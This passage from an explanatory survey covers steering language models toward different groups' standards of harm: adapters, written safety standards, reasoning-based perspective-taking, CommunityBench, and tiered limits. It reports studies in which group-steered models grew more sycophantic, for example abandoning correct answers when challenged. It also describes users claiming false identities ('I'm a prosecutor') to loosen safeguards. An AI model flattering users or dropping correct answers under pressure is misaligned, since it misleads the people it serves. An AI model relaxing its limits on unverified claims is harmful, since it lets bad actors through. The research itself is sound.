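on a scale where 1 is the maximum. If A means telling a joke and B means refusing, this model mostly refuses the people who want the joke and mostly tells it to the people who don't.

Testing a steerable model therefore requires data from the group itself. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring

(distance from the group's answers without steering) − (distance with steering)

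Suppose 60% of a group would refuse a request and the unsteered model refuses 50% of the time, so the distance between them is 0.1. If naming the group makes the model refuse 90% of the time, the distance rises to 0.3 and the measure is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. The model moved in the right direction but exaggerated the group's view, as some models did when Occhipinti and colleagues asked them to rate texts as a member of a group.

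### From a reward model to a steerable policy

The simplest method is to train one policy per group, using r(x, y, g) as the reward for group g. To save memory, developers can give each group an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a shared model. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* trained adapters for 13 groups defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. But each user belongs to a group in all five categories, and covering every combination would take 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 adapters, many of them with little data.

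A single policy can instead take the group as part of its input. Each training step draws a prompt and a group, and the reward model scores the response for that group. Training on one group can then help the policy with other groups where their standards overlap. The group can be identified by name or, as in Group Preference Optimization, by some of its past judgments.

A group's standard of harm could also be given to the model in writing. In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained a model to follow plain-language descriptions of what is allowed. One description, for a game company, permits blood and dead bodies but not severed limbs. Another, for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions, prohibits alcohol. When the trained model was given the publisher's description and asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, it wrote about a bar that serves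 juice, coffee and tea. *MOSAIC* (2026) notes that work on pluralism has paid little attention to when models should refuse, which makes *Controllable Safety Alignment* fairly unusual.

The researchers score a response by rating its helpfulness from 0 to 1 and making the number negative if the response breaks the written standard. An unhelpful refusal scores zero. Putting the standard and five examples in GPT-4o-mini's prompt lowered its score from 0.281 to 0.222, which suggests that a model needs training to use such standards well. Newer models may follow them better.

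Best-of-n selection doesn't need a new policy, because the reward model can rank the existing policy's responses by the group's score. However, it can't easily loosen a policy that almost always refuses.

With the two trained routes, the KL penalty determines how closely the policy follows the group's majority. In an earlier example, 80% of a group preferred a joke with a slur, which gave that joke a reward lead of 1.39 points. If the starting model writes both jokes equally often, a policy trained to the theoretical optimum writes the joke with the slur at odds of e^(1.39/β) to 1, where β is the size of the penalty. At β = 1, the odds are 4 to 1, so the policy writes that joke 80% of the time, matching the group's split. At β = 0.1, the odds are about a million to one. With the 0.001 that Bai and colleagues used, a fully trained policy would give every member of the group what the majority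 prefers.

### Does reasoning help a model take a perspective?

*Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhang, McKeown and Muresan, 2025) compares, on two datasets, ways to make two small models adopt a stated perspective. In Value Kaleidoscope, the model is given a situation, such as stealing food to feed orphans, and a value, such as the right to life, and must decide whether the value supports the action, opposes it or does neither. In OpinionQA, the model must pick a named group's most common answer to a question.

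| Method | Value Kaleidoscope, Llama 3 8B | Value Kaleidoscope, Qwen2.5 7B | OpinionQA, Llama 3 8B | OpinionQA, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to reason, no training | 62.4% | 65.5% | 53.5% | 55.7% |
| Train on answers only | 77.1% | 78.8% | 67.7% | 69.4% |
| Train on human-written reasoning | 78.7% | 79.4% | – | – |
| Train on AI-written reasoning | 76.9% | 76.1% | 65.8% | 66.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 81.3% | 72.3% | 70.2% |

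In the last method, the model reasons before answering and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. This method did best in every test and beat GPT-4.1 without training (76.5% and 66.3%). For Llama, it matched the other training methods with only 10–20% of the training examples on Value Kaleidoscope and 25–30% on OpinionQA.

Reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement, because training on AI-written reasoning did worse than training on answers without reasoning. The study didn't include reinforcement learning without reasoning, so it's unclear how much the reasoning contributes.

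The reasoning was also hard to audit. Another language model read it without the perspective and picked the answer the reasoning supported. Its pick matched Llama's answer 77% of the time on Value Kaleidoscope and 70% on OpinionQA when Llama had been trained with reinforcement learning, compared with 90% and 95% when Llama had been trained on AI-written reasoning. In the less clear reasoning, the model often compared several viewpoints before choosing one. A developer might learn little from such reasoning about why a model labeled a response harmful to a group.

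On OpinionQA, the reward counts only a group's most common answer as correct, whether 51% or 95% of the group chose it. The tests are also multiple-choice, so they don't measure whether a model can write something a group would find acceptable.

### CommunityBench

*CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) covers many more groups. It tests 17 language models on 12,149 items built from 6,919 Reddit communities. In three tasks, the model receives a profile of a community and has to pick the comment members preferred, predict how their preferences were distributed, or write a reply in the community's style. In the fourth, it has to identify the community from a set of comments and their estimated support.

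The best model, DeepSeek-V3, picked the preferred comment 40% of the time. Items had four options on average, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time. Predicting the distribution was harder. DeepSeek-R1's predictions were closest to the real distributions by one common measure, but its top choice matched the community's only 10% of the time. This can happen if a model gives nearly equal shares to every option.

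GPT-4o identified the right community 84% of the time. Most of that accuracy came from recognizing the text, since the model kept 92% of it without the information about preferences. Models also did worse on communities with fewer subscribers. This is a concern for steering because a general model may be least likely to have learned the standards of small communities.

These results are only indirect evidence about harm. Reddit reports a comment's upvotes minus its downvotes, so the researchers had to estimate the separate totals. People also vote for comments because they are funny, not just because they are acceptable. Lin and Wei suggest adding moderation records in future work. The comments a community removes would be better evidence of its standard of harm than its upvotes.

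### Equal data, unequal results

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* tested whether steering a model to a group's opinions also changes how sycophantic it is. The researchers rewrote OpinionQA survey questions as chat messages and wrote replies arguing for each possible answer. They used DPO to train four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to prefer the reply that matched a group's most common answer.

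Groups being compared got the same questions and the same number of training pairs, 28,170 each for Democrats and Republicans. The table shows how often the models favored the group's most common answer on 265 new questions, averaged over the four models:

| Group | Before training | After DPO | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 |
| Republicans | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
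| Women | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| Never married | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |
| Married or partnered | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |

The differences in gains were statistically significant within each of these pairs, but not by education or income. Democrats started ahead and gained more, and women overtook men. A developer can't assume that equal data will serve groups equally well, though unequal gains aren't necessarily unfair, because some groups may be more divided or hold opinions further from the starting model's. Just naming the group in the prompt raised the average match across all 13 groups by about 1 point, compared with 7 for DPO.

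The researchers then measured sycophancy in seven ways, using questions that named no group. In one test, the models replied to people whom a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong. Models trained on Democrats' opinions gave more emotional support than those trained on Republicans' opinions, by about 0.27 points on a 5-point scale. In another test, a user challenged the model's answer with "Are you sure?" The Republican-trained models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one on 13% of questions, and the Democrat-trained models did so on 10%.

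Only three of the seven measures varied across groups more than chance would explain. Models often became more sycophantic on one measure and less on another, so an average over all seven would hide much of the change. Some of the change may not be sycophancy, since a model trained on opinions about work and family will judge a family dispute differently. The researchers trained each adapter only once, so some differences could come from randomness in training.

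Training a policy on one group's standard of harm can change its behavior in other areas. For example, a developer who steers a model toward a group's view of offensive jokes should also check whether the model has become worse at correcting that group's medical misconceptions.

### Should the standard of harm depend on the group?

The usual argument for varying the standard has four premises:

1. Groups differ in what they judge harmful.
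2. Some of these differences are legitimate, so no single standard is right for everyone.
3. A response affects mainly the user and the user's group.
4. The chatbot can know which group's standard applies.

There is decent evidence that groups differ in what they consider unsafe. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, found only eight safety datasets that record both raters' demographics and where they come from. In six of them, a rater's cultural region, such as Latin America, helped predict safety ratings even after accounting for age, gender and ethnicity. They estimate that developers who ignored culture would label about 10% of items safe even though people from some cultural background consider them unsafe. But cultural region explained only about 5% of the variation between raters, so it is a weak predictor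 of an individual's ratings.

Some differences also seem legitimate. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues give the example of alcohol, which is legal for adults in most Western countries and prohibited in many others. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, add that a single standard isn't neutral, because it often comes from fewer than 100 crowd workers, mostly in the US. But a group's standard can rest on prejudice or a factual mistake. If a group considers any mention of gay couples harmful, its difference from other groups is not by itself a reason for a chatbot to adopt its standard.

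The premise that a response affects mainly the user's group is often false. Instructions for poisoning a neighbor are equally dangerous whatever the user's culture. Offensive speech can also affect people outside the user's group, as in the earlier example where 58% of raters prefer a joke with a slur, 40% prefer the clean version and 2% object to both.

A steerable chatbot could tell the joke with the slur to the 58%, tell the clean joke to the 40% and refuse the 2%. Every user would get their favorite response, but if the slur demeans people among the 40%, they may still hear it when someone else repeats the joke. Kirk and colleagues warn of a worse case, in which someone steers a model to produce misogynistic comments in bulk and posts them online. The reward model can help if the developer sets g to the group the response is about instead of the group asking for it. This is closer to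 jury learning, where many moderators gave extra jury seats to the targets of a comment.

Even when a response affects only members of the group, the majority's standard may override the wishes of dissenters. If most members of a religious group consider information about contraception harmful, a chatbot steered to that standard would withhold it from a member who wants it and may have few other places to ask. Better data about the group wouldn't help, because the chatbot would already be representing the majority accurately. Letting users choose their own standard would help, provided that a parent, an employer or a government can't choose it for them.

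But a chatbot that lets users choose a standard of harm has to rely on what they say about themselves, which may be false. If it discusses how criminals select victims with anyone who says "I'm a prosecutor," criminals can say that too. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues deal with this by letting only authorized people, such as a company's safety experts, write a standard, which the model's provider then reviews. Ordinary users can't change it. This is reasonable for a game company, but it gives no say to people in an organization who disagree with its standard. Checking each user's religion or ethnicity instead would be intrusive, and Kirk and colleagues list profiling and loss of privacy among the risks of personalization.

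A safer rule would let an unverified claim make the chatbot stricter for that user but not more permissive about serious harm. Someone who falsely claims to avoid alcohol gets a duller story, which does little damage. The rule fails only when one person sets the standard for another.

### Fixed limits, and who sets them

The main reply to these objections is that standards should vary only within fixed limits. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) likewise argues that pluralism must be bounded and that a model shouldn't act on every preference people express. Kirk and colleagues propose three tiers:

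- Tier one prohibits content that is very likely to be illegal, such as terrorist material, sexual content about children and threats of violence. The company that provides the model must enforce this.
- Tier two contains further restrictions and requirements chosen by the model's provider or by a company that builds an application with it.
- Tier three contains the user's own preferences.

A lower tier can't override a higher one. With a reward model, the chatbot gives the response with the highest r(x, y, g) among those the first two tiers allow. If tier two prohibits slurs, the 58% and the 40% both get the clean joke, and the 2% still get a refusal. The 58% scored the clean joke only one point below their favorite, which is a small loss if the slur does serious harm to others.

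The limits work well for poison and threats, because almost every group would prohibit them anyway. They are harder to set for slurs, blasphemy or sexual health, where groups disagree about whether a response is harmful. Kirk and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model could express different political views within the limits of liberal democratic values, which would exclude fascism. Some groups reject that standard, though it seems right to many people. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't specified which principles should decide what belongs in each tier.

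If the law sets tier one, a country's ban on criticizing the state religion would become a limit that no user could change, and the dissenters who most needed protection would lose it. Letting companies set the limits would again leave a developer choosing the jury, with wider effects, because a restriction set by a model's provider applies to every application built on it.

A jury could set the limits instead, with seats for both the likely users and the people a response might harm. The model would then use the group's own standard to choose among the responses the jury accepts. Jurors would have to say whether each response is acceptable, not just which is better. Someone would still have to allot the seats. Kirk and colleagues point out that enforcement would be incomplete, because people with enough skill and computing power can run an openly released model without the limits.
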